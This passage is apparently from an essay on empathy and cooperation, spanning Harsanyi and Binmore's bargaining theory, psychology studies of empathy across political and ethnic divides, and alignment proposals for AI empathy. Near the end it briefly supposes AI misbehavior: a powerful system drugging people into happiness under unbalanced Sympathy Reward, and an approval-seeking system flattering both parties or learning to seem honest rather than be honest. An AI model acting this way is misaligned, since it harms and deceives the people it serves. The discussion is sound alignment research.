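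Empathetic preferences are easy to confuse with *sympathetic preferences*, partly because they used to be called "extended sympathy". A sympathetic preference is the kind of concern that a concern weight measures. Ingrid has one if she would give up ten minutes of sailing so that Yusuf could have an hour's rest. She has an empathetic preference if she would rather be Yusuf resting for an hour than Ingrid sailing for an hour. She could have this empathetic preference without caring about Yusuf at all.

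In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), Binmore gives a biological example of a sympathetic preference. Evolution should lead an animal to count a full cousin's reproductive success as worth one eighth of its own. That is a concern weight of 1/9, or about 0.11, which would be too low for cousins to cooperate in Tanya and Cinque's game.

Harsanyi showed that empathetic preferences can be described by a single rate of exchange. His argument starts with scales that measure how much a person wants something by the gambles they would accept. On Yusuf's scale, the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. If he is indifferent between a guaranteed three hours of leave and a gamble with a 25% chance of the best outcome and a 75% chance of the worst, then three hours of leave scores 0.25.

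1. Suppose Ingrid empathises with Yusuf completely. When she imagines being him, she ranks every outcome and every gamble as he does.
2. Two scales of this kind that agree about every gamble can differ only in where they place zero and in the size of their units.
3. So the value she puts on being Yusuf in some outcome is *V* times his own score, plus a constant. The value of being herself is *U* times her own score, plus another constant.
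4. The constants drop out when she compares gains. A gain of one unit on his scale counts for *V* and a gain of one unit on hers counts for *U*, so the ratio of *V* to *U* is all that she needs.

Understanding happens in the first step, and it doesn't require Ingrid to adopt Yusuf's values. When she imagines being Yusuf, she ranks an afternoon of thirst above a secret lunch, but she still has lunch herself.

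### Twelve hours of leave

Suppose Ingrid and Yusuf's employer offers them twelve hours of paid leave to share, but only if they agree on how to divide it. Yusuf would rest at the end of his fasting days, and Ingrid would go sailing. To keep the sums simple, assume each of them values every extra hour as much as the last.

Ingrid asks herself whether, if she had an equal chance of waking up as either of them, she would rather Yusuf got one more hour of rest or Ingrid got two more hours of sailing. She doesn't mind which, so her rate is two hours of sailing to one hour of rest.

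*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) describes three ways to settle such a problem. The *Nash bargaining solution* predicts what two rational people would agree to if each pursued only their own advantage, and in this case it maximises the product of their gains. The *egalitarian solution* equalises the gains after converting them at the agreed rate. The *utilitarian solution* maximises the total gain after the same conversion.

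| Solution | Ingrid's hours | Yusuf's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 6 | 6 |
| Egalitarian, at Ingrid's rate | 8 | 4 |
| Utilitarian, at Ingrid's rate | 0 | 12 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules divide the hours differently from the same judgement that Yusuf gets more out of an hour than Ingrid does. The egalitarian rule gives Ingrid more hours because she needs more of them to gain as much as he does. The utilitarian rule gives Yusuf all the hours because he gains more from each one.

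Binmore argues in his lecture that the choice between these rules depends on enforcement. If an outside authority will hold people to the deal they would have made without knowing who they would turn out to be, the result is utilitarian. Without one, anyone who came out badly would ask to toss the coin again, so only a deal that treats both people equally well will last. Ingrid, who gets no hours under the utilitarian deal, would have good reason to withdraw from it unless the employer could stop her.

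The Nash solution doesn't require a rate for converting one person's gains into the other's. If we counted each of Yusuf's hours a thousand times, the product of the two gains would still be largest at six hours each. So two people can reach an agreement without comparing their gains, but they need to compare them to judge whether the agreement is fair.

### Whose rate?

The rate in this example is Ingrid's own. If Yusuf thinks that an hour of rest is worth an hour of sailing, his egalitarian division is six hours each, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer his rate or hers. Ingrid also has an incentive to exaggerate how much Yusuf benefits from each hour, because a higher estimate gives her more hours.

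Many economists think that no rate for converting one person's satisfaction into another's could be correct, because their units are unrelated. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with Jeremy Bentham's remark that you might as well add twenty apples to twenty pears. Binmore agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little content if comparisons of utility between people were impossible. That is a reason to hope they are possible, but it doesn't show that they are.

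Harsanyi tried to get from private rates to a common one by imagining people who have forgotten even their empathetic preferences. He argued that rational people in identical situations would form identical empathetic preferences. In his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues, Binmore objects that we cannot know which preferences these people would form and have no reason to substitute them for our own.

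His own answer is that people learn their rates by imitating those around them, so members of one culture come to use similar rates. He predicts that a culture's rate will shift over time until the egalitarian solution matches the Nash solution, so that "fairness" gives people just what their bargaining power would have got them anyway. Fairness then makes a difference only while the rate is still adjusting to changed circumstances.

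Suppose Ingrid and Yusuf's workplace has settled on a rate of one to one, which gives them six hours each. The employer then doubles every hour Yusuf takes. At the old rate, the egalitarian division is now eight hours each, because Yusuf's eight use up only four of the original twelve. Hard bargaining would give Ingrid six and Yusuf twelve. The customary rate protects Ingrid for a while, but on Binmore's theory it will drift towards counting two of Yusuf's hours as equal to one of hers.

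If Binmore is right, the rate reflects a society's habits and may not be admirable. He mentions the poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who was expected to know that his fair share was small. A shared rate is also least available where it would be most useful. People who grew up in the same place may have one, but Ingrid and Yusuf may not, and no culture has taught people how to compare lives with paperclips.

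Asking Ingrid which person she would rather be raises a further difficulty. Yusuf's faith is part of why the fast matters to him, and if she imagines having that faith, along with his memories and temperament, little of Ingrid remains to have a preference. If she keeps her own outlook, it may affect the rate. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, concludes that Harsanyi's model does not let us compare the strength of different people's preferences, and that several newer models have the same fault.

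These objections arise when Ingrid tries to measure Yusuf's gains and her own on one scale. They don't undermine the claim that she can represent his ranking without adopting it.

### Machines with a shared yardstick

Kampik and colleagues faced the same problem when designing agents that look for compromises. They argue that when no set of actions is best for everyone, agents can resolve the conflict only if they share a system of values that makes their gains comparable. They split each agent's evaluation into two parts. The first works out the consequences of a set of actions for that agent and differs between agents. The second scores those consequences and is the same for all agents.

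In the main example, two cars approach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. The slow car needs 20 units of time to get through, and the fast car needs 10.

| What the cars do | Slow car's score | Fast car's score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow car goes first | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fast car goes first | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Both drive | −∞ | −∞ |

The simplest version of the agent pursues its own best outcome as long as the other agent would find that outcome acceptable. When two cars follow this rule, each prefers to go first and the other could accept that, so both drive. They crash even though each has a perfectly accurate model of what the other wants. The improved versions multiply the two cars' scores for each outcome, which gives 0.8 if the slow car goes first and 0.9 if the fast car does, so the fast car goes first.

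The shared system works here because both cars value avoiding delay. Neither has to adopt the other's destination. In a second example, two agents choosing a concert have different tastes. Agent A would most like to hear Bach with B, and B would most like to hear Mozart with A. Here Kampik and colleagues assign each agent's scores directly instead of using the shared scoring of consequences. One version of their algorithm sends both agents to Mozart, which scores 3 for A and 4 for B. The most elaborate version sends both to Bach, which scores 6 for A and 1.1 for B, only 0.1 more than B would have got by going to a concert alone.

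The totals are 7 and 7.1, so which outcome is better overall depends on exactly how many of B's points one of A's is worth. The shared values were supposed to determine this, but they weren't used to produce the numbers.

Kampik and colleagues also overstate what agents need. The cars have to agree on what happens if neither gives way and on a rule for choosing, but they don't need a common unit. Multiplying one car's scores by a thousand would not change which car goes first, for the same reason that it didn't change the Nash solution for the twelve hours of leave. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The design assumes that agents can observe everything relevant, and in the examples every agent runs the same kind of program.

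### The understanding that cooperation needs

To cooperate with Yusuf, and not just be kind to him, Ingrid must understand how he sees his fast, including what he would count as breaking it and how much he would mind. Otherwise she may try to help by urging him to drink water.

When their priorities differ, she needs the kind of detail that the perspective-taking recruiters looked for. Suppose some of the twelve hours fall just before sunset, which Yusuf prefers, and the rest at weekends, which Ingrid prefers. How strongly each of them prefers one kind of hour to the other can be judged without a common scale, because it only involves comparing one person's own preferences.

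To respect each other's boundaries, people with opposing goals need to know what the other side would regard as interference. If Ingrid thought religion harmful, she and Yusuf could still agree that he wouldn't preach to her children and she wouldn't mock his prayers. Each would have to know which remarks the other found intolerable, but wouldn't have to see why from the other's point of view.

Feeling the appeal of another person's value can provide evidence that helps in understanding it. Ingrid may have learned from her moment at the table that Yusuf finds the fast a pleasure as well as a hardship, which she might not have thought to ask about. But she should check this with him, since what she felt could have been her own liking for ritual.

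Understanding what another agent values gives no reason to respect it, as the cars' collision showed. When Ingrid could profit at Yusuf's expense without facing consequences, she also needs either some concern for his success or a rule that protects it. Neither requires her to share his feelings.

Understanding another person's values does not require adopting them, and adopting them can make cooperation harder. Yusuf is fasting and wants to rest before sunset, while Ingrid wants her weekends free, so they can each have most of what they want. If Ingrid took up the fast, she would also want to rest before sunset, and they would compete for the same hours.

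## Empathy across moral and political divisions

Ingrid and Yusuf only have to get along with each other, but most people who disagree about religion or politics belong to groups, so they have allies to feel for as well as opponents. Concern for one person can then hurt someone else.

### Caring about one member of a group

*Empathy and the Collective Good* (Batson, 1995) describes two studies in which participants could use resources to benefit themselves, their whole group or one other member. One study induced empathy for a particular member, and the other asked participants how much empathy they already felt for that person. In both, participants who felt high empathy gave more to that person, and the group as a whole ended up with less.

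Oceja and Jiménez (2007), in *Beyond Egoism and Group Identity*, used a similar procedure in Madrid. Each woman had two blocks of eight raffle tickets and believed she was in a group of four. She could keep each block, give it to one other member, or give it to the group. Only a block given to the group grew, from eight tickets to twelve, with three going to each member.

Suppose a participant puts a weight of λ on one other member's tickets, 1 − λ on her own, and none on the other two members'. She values keeping a block at 8(1 − λ), giving it to that member at 8λ, and giving it to the group at 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3. One of the first two is always worth at least 4, so she never gives to the group. When λ rises above 1/2, she switches from keeping the block to giving it to that member, but either way the four members get four fewer tickets in total than if she had given it to the group. If she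 instead put a weight above 5/14, or about 0.36, on the combined tickets of all three others, she would give to the group.

Before deciding, some of the women read a note in which another member described how her boyfriend had left her. The table shows the average number of tickets that each woman's choices produced in the first experiment, including shares of the group's tickets.

| What the woman read | For herself | For the writer | For all four members |
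|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 11.0 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| The note, with an instruction to stay objective | 10.2 | 3.5 | 20.7 |
| The note, with an instruction to imagine the writer's feelings | 7.4 | 5.4 | 22.3 |

Both the writer and the group gained. Oceja and Jiménez conclude that empathy led the women to favour the writer without harming the collective good, but judging by the averages, they hardly favoured her. In the first two experiments, the 54 women who read the note gave its writer only 2 of their 108 blocks directly. Nearly everything else she received was her share of what they gave to the group.

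Oceja and Jiménez suggest that feeling for one person can make people more aware that others may have needs too. If so, this could help cooperation, but the three experiments had only 34, 30 and 31 usable participants, all women. In the first, the two groups who read the note did not differ significantly in how much empathy they reported. The results don't overturn Batson's, but they suggest that the harm he found is avoidable.

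Batson and Ahmad (2009) argue in *Empathy-induced altruism* that altruism motivated by empathy can sometimes threaten the collective good more than selfishness does. One plausible reason is that people disapprove of a colleague who pockets shared money, but may admire one who gives it to a friend in trouble.

### Rivals in pain

The women in Madrid had no reason to dislike anyone in their group. In a 2010 brain-imaging experiment, Grit Hein and colleagues had football fans watch supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could spare the other person some pain by taking it themselves, and they did this more often for supporters of their own team. According to Scientific American's *Can Empathic Concern Actually Increase Political Polarization?*, the researchers concluded that activity in the insula, a region involved in sharing pain, can motivate people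 to make sacrifices to help others. An opposing signal in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, reduced the urge to help.

Mina Cikara, Emile Bruneau and Rebecca Saxe reviewed research on empathy between groups in *Us and Them* (2011). *Empathy During Crises* summarises the review as showing that people usually feel less empathy for outsiders, and that in competition they can enjoy a rival's pain and resent a rival's pleasure. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues found both reactions in people on competing teams in *Their pain gives us pleasure* (2014). The researchers attribute the bias to antipathy towards the other team, because participants did not feel unusually strong empathy for their own.

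Rival football fans and members of competing teams want opposite results but needn't disagree about anything else, whereas relations between nations and ethnic groups involve more than competition. *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2017) examines Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. In all three cases, people who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to see it harmed. Greater empathy for their own group was associated with the opposite. Both relationships held after controlling for people's general level of empathic concern.

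If these associations are causal, a programme that raised empathy for both groups equally might achieve nothing, because its effects could cancel out. To work, it would have to narrow the gap between people's empathy for their own group and their empathy for the other. *Minding the Gap* reports experiments in which short descriptions narrowed this gap when they drew attention away from group membership and towards what individuals were thinking. The descriptions seem to have worked by reducing favouritism, not by increasing empathy overall.

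### Feeling for one's own party

In 2020 the political scientists Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland reported that Americans with more empathic concern were more hostile to the opposing party. In their survey of 1,000 people, those with the highest possible empathic concern score were about 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give the other party the worst rating. But they were about 32 points more likely to say they wouldn't mind at all if a relative married one of its supporters or a neighbour put up one of its signs.

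Simas and colleagues also had 1,232 students read about a protest that stopped a speech and left a bystander injured. The speaker had insulted either the student's own party or the other one. Students with fairly high empathic concern were more in favour of silencing a speaker who had insulted their own party (3.77 against 3.22 on a seven-point scale). They were also more likely to find the injury at least slightly amusing when the bystander had come to hear that speaker. But in both versions, students with more empathic concern had more sympathy for the bystander. The researchers think that people with high empathic concern feel more for their own side and become angry with anyone who seems to harm it.

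Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, repeated both studies in the Netherlands. "Affective polarization" means liking some parties and disliking others, whatever one thinks of their policies. Among 1,258 voters, those with the most empathic concern rated their favourite party about 1.1 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than those with the least, and their least favourite about 0.8 points lower. In the experiment, students with more empathic concern were not significantly more biased about whom to silence, which contradicts the American result. The experiment had 438 participants instead of the planned 900, too few for a fair test of whether participants enjoyed the bystander's injury.

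Perspective-taking looked more promising. Students who scored high on it treated speakers from both sides more alike, and voters who scored high on it seemed less polarized. But the result for voters appeared only when the researchers compared people with similar empathic concern and other characteristics. Without that adjustment, good perspective-takers were very slightly more polarized than other voters. Perspective-taking and empathic concern tend to go together, so it would be hard to encourage one without changing the other, as Gillissen and colleagues admit.

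Skill at reading emotions, which Allamong and Peterson (2021) call "empathic ability" in *Screw Those Guys*, may not help either. Dolan (2021), in *Heightened empathy might exacerbate political polarization rather than mitigate it*, reports their finding that partisans with more of this skill tended to feel less sympathy for a suffering person when the situation conflicted with their politics. However, *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* found that hostility to foreigners reduced compassion less in people with more empathic personalities.

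### When the other person seems immoral

None of this evidence separates disapproving of someone's values from simply supporting the opposing political side. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* (Casey, Vanman and Barlow, 2023) comes closer to doing so. In four studies, 4,737 people in the United States and Britain read about someone with an ordinary misfortune, such as a sprained ankle. The person was a political ally, an opponent or someone whose politics the researchers didn't mention.

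Participants felt less concern for political opponents. In the first study, American liberals rated their concern at 6.7 out of 10 for another liberal and 4.8 for a conservative. Conservatives rated theirs at 6.7 for another conservative and 6.0 for a liberal, a difference that could have been due to chance. Liberals also showed the stronger bias in the later studies, but an earlier study of injured protesters in three countries found that both sides reduced their empathy equally. Whether one side is generally more biased therefore remains unsettled.

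Casey and colleagues found that participants felt less empathy for opponents partly because they judged them to be immoral, beyond any effect of disliking them or finding them dissimilar. This matters for cooperation because it suggests that affective empathy is weakest when people's goals conflict. For example, a neighbour who thinks a hunter is cruel may feel little when the hunter sprains his ankle.

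However, in the first study, how well participants thought they could imagine a person's feelings did not differ significantly between allies and opponents. Participants seem to have believed that they understood opponents even though they felt less for them. The study did not test their accuracy, so they may have been wrong.

### Thinking like a rival

Considering an opponent's point of view can also make people act more selfishly. In one exercise in *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), by Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman, participants represented rival groups that fished the same limited stock. Those who considered the other groups' perspectives said a smaller share would be fair for themselves than other participants did, but then took more.

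Epley and colleagues call this *reactive egoism*. Thinking about the others led participants to expect selfishness from them, especially in competition. Participants then took more to avoid losing out, even though perspective-taking had made their judgments fairer.

Perspective-taking helped both sides in Galinsky's job negotiation because neither could gain anything without the other's agreement. Someone dividing up a fishery, however, can act on her suspicions before anyone agrees to anything. This makes it risky for political opponents to predict each other's behavior, since they often have false and unflattering beliefs about each other. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* cites research showing that Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's willingness to use political violence. A partisan who started from that belief and carefully imagined her opponents' plans might prepare for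 a fight that most of them didn't want.

### Conversations on the doorstep

The best-tested method for overcoming such hostility is conversation. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a trial with 501 voters in South Florida. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. The conversations produced a lasting reduction in prejudice.

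*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three larger trials, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, listened without criticism and gave arguments. In some conversations, the canvasser and voter also exchanged personal stories. Only the conversations with this exchange had a detectable effect, reducing prejudice and increasing support for inclusive policies for at least four months.

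The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. A trial about transgender people produced an effect of the same size, and a trial conducted by telephone produced one half as large. An effect this small may still be worthwhile for a campaign that reaches many people, because most attempts at persuasion on such topics have no lasting effect.

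The role of empathy is less clear. In the second trial, some canvassers showed voters a video of someone else's story without asking them to recall anything similar from their own lives, and this also worked. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tried to separate these techniques in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* Their results support "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experience rather than imagining it for oneself.

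Listening may also contribute less to persuasion than its advocates hoped. In *Listen for a Change?* (2025), Erik Santoro, Broockman and colleagues tested the effects of listening and storytelling separately in video calls with about 1,500 Americans. Hearing a story about an immigrant reduced prejudice, and some of the effect remained five weeks later. Attentive, non-judgmental listening improved participants' opinion of the person they were talking to but did not make the story more persuasive.

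That improved opinion may matter more for cooperation than the persuasion does. The canvassing trials all measured changes in attitude, and someone who changes her mind about a policy no longer disagrees with the canvasser about it, so the trials don't show that two people can cooperate while their values still conflict. The hunter doesn't want to be talked out of hunting, but he might welcome a conversation that improved his opinion of his neighbour, and it might make him more willing to agree to a truce over the leaflets. The researchers did not offer participants an agreement of this kind.

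### Believing that empathy is useful

Luiza Santos and three colleagues tried to persuade partisans that empathy would help their own side. Their four studies, published in 2022, had 4,748 participants in total. In the experiments, some participants read an argument that empathizing with opponents makes people more persuasive, and others read that such empathy is a weakness. Those who read the first argument became less hostile to the other party and, according to Stanford News (2022), more inclined to seek common ground.

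In the last study, participants wrote a message about gun laws to members of the other party. Messages from people who had read material in favour of empathy made readers less hostile and moved their opinions closer to the writer's. The blogger Gaskell reports that readers were 64% more likely to find these messages persuasive, but this is a relative figure, so it doesn't measure how many were persuaded.

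One group read that empathy was harmful, so some of the difference between the groups may come from making that group more hostile. The laboratory inductions had the same weakness. Nobody knows how long the benefits last, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathizing With the Opposition May Make You More Politically Persuasive*. Santos and colleagues measured warmth, changed opinions and a stated wish to cooperate, but it is easy to say you want to cooperate when you have nothing to give up.

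A much larger experiment suggests that warmth may not be enough. In 2024 Jan Voelkel and colleagues published a test of 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Many reduced hostility between the parties, and some of the most effective introduced participants to likeable people with different political beliefs. Other treatments, such as correcting false beliefs about what the other side wanted, did the most to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Better prediction of the other side therefore did more than sympathy to strengthen people's commitment to shared rules, though the study measured that commitment by questionnaire rather than by observing behavior.

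Evidence of changed behavior is rarer. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage studied young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace workshop with members of other ethnic groups. A year later, participants expressed more empathy for the other groups than comparable people who hadn't attended, and they gave more money to help poor children from those groups. The workshop included much besides empathy, and giving to children is generosity rather than cooperation, but the study shows that such contact can affect what people do as well as what they say.

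### Bloom and Zaki

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people should not rely on affective empathy as a moral guide, though he does not object to kindness or to understanding people. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Such empathy favours people who are attractive, nearby or similar to us. It is also insensitive to numbers, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand strangers a thousand times as strongly as that of one.

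Bloom cites another experiment by Batson, in which participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of children who had been waiting longer or were in greater need. About three quarters of those told to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those told to stay objective. Bloom also argues that empathy for victims makes people eager to punish whoever hurt them. He recommends "rational compassion", a concern for others' welfare that is guided by reasoning and doesn't involve sharing their feelings.

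Jamil Zaki, one of Santos's co-authors, accepts that people often empathize selectively but denies that they have to. In his view, empathy depends on motives. People avoid it when it would be painful, expensive or helpful to a competitor, and seek it when they want to be close to someone or to think well of themselves. On this view, the bias comes from how people use empathy, and they can learn to use it differently.

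Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about empathy affect how they respond to other groups. Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck reported in 2014 that people who thought empathy could be developed made more effort when it was difficult, for example by listening longer to someone of another race. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, researchers encouraged some of 200 Americans to believe that empathy is unlimited and others to believe that it runs out, then had them all read testimony from Syrian refugees who had been tortured. The researchers argue that believing in unlimited empathy can make people more willing to help other groups. But almost anyone would condemn torture, so a reader could sympathise with these refugees without having to forgive them for anything.

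Social pressure may also discourage people from empathizing with opponents. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes survey research in which partisans felt more empathy for the other side than they expected fellow partisans to feel. If partisans hide this empathy to avoid disapproval, each will keep thinking their own is unusual, and telling them that fellow partisans feel more empathy than they expect might help.

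Bloom's defenders can reply that if people must decide where to direct their empathy, the moral judgement comes from their reasoning about who deserves it. This is a fair point about moral judgement but a weaker objection to using empathy for cooperation, because someone can know that she should deal fairly with an opponent and still want to cheat him. Empathy that she deliberately seeks out may give her the motive she lacked. But rational compassion would also provide a motive, and on Batson's account people help out of concern rather than shared feeling.

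Zaki's reply also doesn't explain why anyone would make the effort to empathize with an opponent. Santos and colleagues gave their participants a reason by promising that empathy would help them win arguments. The neighbour who wants a truce over the leaflets has a similar reason to spend an evening listening to the hunter. She has much less reason to listen if she would rather fight him, so empathy between opponents may sometimes result from wanting to cooperate rather than cause it.

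## Building affective empathy into AI systems

The designer of an artificial agent can decide in advance how strongly it responds to others. Yoshida and Man did this by adding the Partner's hunger to the Possessor's own drive, which was easy because their simulation stored each agent's hunger as a number. No such number is available for a human or another company's program, so outside a simulation an agent would have to estimate the other's state from what it observes, and that estimate would have to change the agent's own drive. Proposed designs differ in whose standards the agent uses to judge how well the other is doing.

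### Empathy as a by-product

Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that AI systems might develop some empathy without being designed to. His argument starts from a problem that brains and many AI systems share.

1. An agent receives rewards in only a few kinds of situation, such as eating when hungry. But to plan, it has to judge many situations that it has never been in.
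2. It therefore learns a *reward model*, which takes the agent's internal description of a situation and predicts the reward.
3. The internal description uses the same concepts for the agent and for others. Learning "eating chocolate" once for oneself and again for everyone else would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
4. "Someone else is eating chocolate" therefore gets a description close to that of "I am eating chocolate", and the reward model predicts some reward for both.

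An agent that learns its reward function can respond to another's pleasure or pain as partly its own, even though only its own experiences were ever rewarded. Millidge contrasts this agent with an idealised planner that knows its reward function exactly and doesn't need to learn one. Such a planner could simulate people perfectly and still be indifferent to their distress.

Millidge explains mirror neurons in the same way. These are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. He thinks they simply represent the action, whoever performs it, and he expects artificial networks trained among other agents to develop similar units. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), Robyn Wyrick reported finding such patterns in small networks that had learned a simple cooperative game. But a network can use the same pattern to represent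 its own actions and those of others without caring about the others.

The account gives less reason to expect empathy between partners with different values, because it implies that the response weakens as the other becomes less similar and the descriptions of self and other overlap less. Millidge thinks an AI system trained on human writing might represent people's experiences as close to its own, but he notes that a program running in a data centre has nothing like a human body. One of his readers worried that an AI with none of our basic drives would have no shared basis for relating its experiences to ours, and so would learn to model people separately from itself.

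Another reader pointed out that overlap may teach an agent the wrong lesson. An agent that watches someone enjoy chocolate might learn that chocolate would be good for itself, rather than that it is good when the other person eats chocolate. If there is only one bar, the agent could then end up competing with that person for it.

### Whether the effect would last

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI systems safe, thinks the spillover would disappear almost at once. Suppose an agent's reward model predicts 10 units of reward when the agent is about to eat chocolate and, through overlap, 2 units when Cinque is about to eat it. Each time Cinque eats the chocolate, the agent gets no reward. If the model corrects a fifth of its error each time, its prediction falls from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.28, and reaches about 0.2 after ten times.

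*Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) argues that a learner comes to separate its feelings about its own experiences from its feelings about other people's, much as a child learns to tell feta from tofu. The two look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel hopeful about feta, but after the first bite the child's feelings about one no longer affect feelings about the other. Adults are even less likely to confuse their own lunch with somebody else's. Byrnes accepts that the overlap in meaning lasts, since the same brain cells help to represent tofu whoever is eating it, but he denies that the overlap in motivation does. If he is right, this kind of learning produces stable cognitive empathy but only slight, short-lived affective empathy.

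Adults do respond to other people's pain, so something must preserve the response in humans. Millidge cites a brain-recording study in which Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents first showed empathy for both sides, then suppressed their response to the other side. If learning had erased that response in infancy, it could not have appeared at all. Replying to critics, Millidge suggested that the brain may turn the spillover into a real reward in some circumstances. He agreed that strong training pressure would otherwise remove the spillover, and he presents it as a starting point that designers could strengthen, not as a finished solution.

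One of Byrnes's readers proposed that no special mechanism is necessary if other people's well-being reliably predicts one's own. In a long repeated game, Cinque's satisfaction might be a good sign that Tanya will also score well, so a model that predicts reward from it makes no error. Byrnes doubts that such a habit would outlast the circumstances that produced it. For example, he learned as a child not to drive, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. An agent that had learned to welcome its partner's success in this way would stop when the partner was no longer useful, much as a LASE agent stops giving.

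### Sympathy as a reward

Byrnes proposes that evolution built the response into the reward itself. According to *Social drives 1* (2025), a circuit deep in the brain issues a real reward when a person thinks a friend is feeling good, and a real punishment when the friend seems to be feeling bad. He calls this "Sympathy Reward". Because the reward actually arrives, the learning process has no error to correct.

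*Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates the difference with a spider. A brain could have an inborn alarm that goes off at the sight of a big spider and also at the thought of one nearby. If only the sight set it off, people would soon learn to stop the fear by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks sympathy works in the same way, which is why people can suffer over a friend who is far away.

This design handles different tastes better than the by-product Millidge describes. The signal depends on how the friend seems to feel, so a person who hates swimming can still be glad that Alice is enjoying her swim. Byrnes adds that people, especially inattentive ones, often want others to have what they would like themselves.

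An agent with only this reward would still be a difficult partner. It could avoid the punishment by ignoring the sufferer, as Nadia's intern did, or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, not really a person, or all right. Anyone who could fake distress could also manipulate the agent.

A more serious problem is that the reward depends on people's feelings, not their aims. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that a very powerful AI system with strong Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it might strap everyone to tables and keep them happy with heroin. The nurse who secretly fed the hunger striker would be acting on a mild version of the same motive.

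*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests a motive with a better target. It proposes that simulating other people creates a weak drive to do what they would prefer, so an AI system that could simulate people's preferences well would already have much of what it needs. A system with this drive would leave the striker's drinks alone. But swindlers also simulate people's preferences, so the drive cannot follow from simulation alone.

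Byrnes balances sympathy with "Approval Reward", which a person receives when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. He thinks it produces people's pride in being honest, their respect for norms and much of their reluctance to override what others want. It also comes close to making people adopt each other's values. In his example, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities love wine, so Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur, and he might keep up the hobby after losing touch with all of them.

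Byrnes notes that programmers, unlike the parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval an AI system seeks. But a system that seeks approval would be a poor go-between for the hunter and his neighbour. If it sought only the hunter's approval, it would probably come to share his view of foxes. If it sought approval from both, it might learn to tell each what they wanted to hear. Byrnes expects that learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest.

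He also considers whether approval can restrain an agent much stronger than everyone else, since some people behave well partly because they might get caught. He tentatively concludes that approval-based motives can survive great differences in power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

According to Byrnes, the same brain circuit makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. He would leave both tendencies out of an AI system. Being able to do so gives designers an advantage over evolution, because an agent without these tendencies could oppose someone's ends without wishing that person harm. The agent would still need another way to discourage defection, since Hwang and Bowles's model suggests that hostility towards people who contribute nothing helps to sustain contributions.

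No one has built an AI system with affective empathy. It would need concepts of human emotions that programmers could locate inside the model, a way to make it apply them to the people it deals with, and rewards tied to the result. Byrnes says that nobody has a detailed enough account of human emotions to start from, and that how strong the sympathy should be is an open question. It could be too weak to have any effect or so strong that it overrides everything else.

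### Judging the other's position by one's own standards

An older and simpler design, Empathic Deep Q-Learning (Empathic DQN), has already been implemented. Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman proposed it in 2019. In ordinary deep Q-learning, a neural network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In Empathic DQN, the agent also uses its own network to estimate the value of being in another agent's position, and combines this with the value of its own action.

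This algorithm implements the imagine-self perspective, and it works for harms that almost every agent would want to avoid, such as a collision. It can fail badly when tastes differ, as Bill and Rose's caps show. Each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Suppose Bill imagines himself in Rose's place but keeps his own tastes, so he still values red at 3 and blue at 1.

| What happens | Bill's gain | Rose's real gain | Rose's gain as Bill sees it |
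|---|---|---|---|
| They swap caps | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Bill gives Rose his cap and gets nothing | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Bill thinks the swap would take a good cap from Rose and leave her with a bad one. If he gives her supposed gain a weight of 0.6 and his own gain 0.4, he values the swap at 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 and turns it down. Yet he would give his cap away for nothing, because he values that at −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. A selfish Bill who could be sure of receiving Rose's cap would agree to the swap, and both of them would be better off. More concern leads to less cooperation here because Bill is wrong about what Rose wants.

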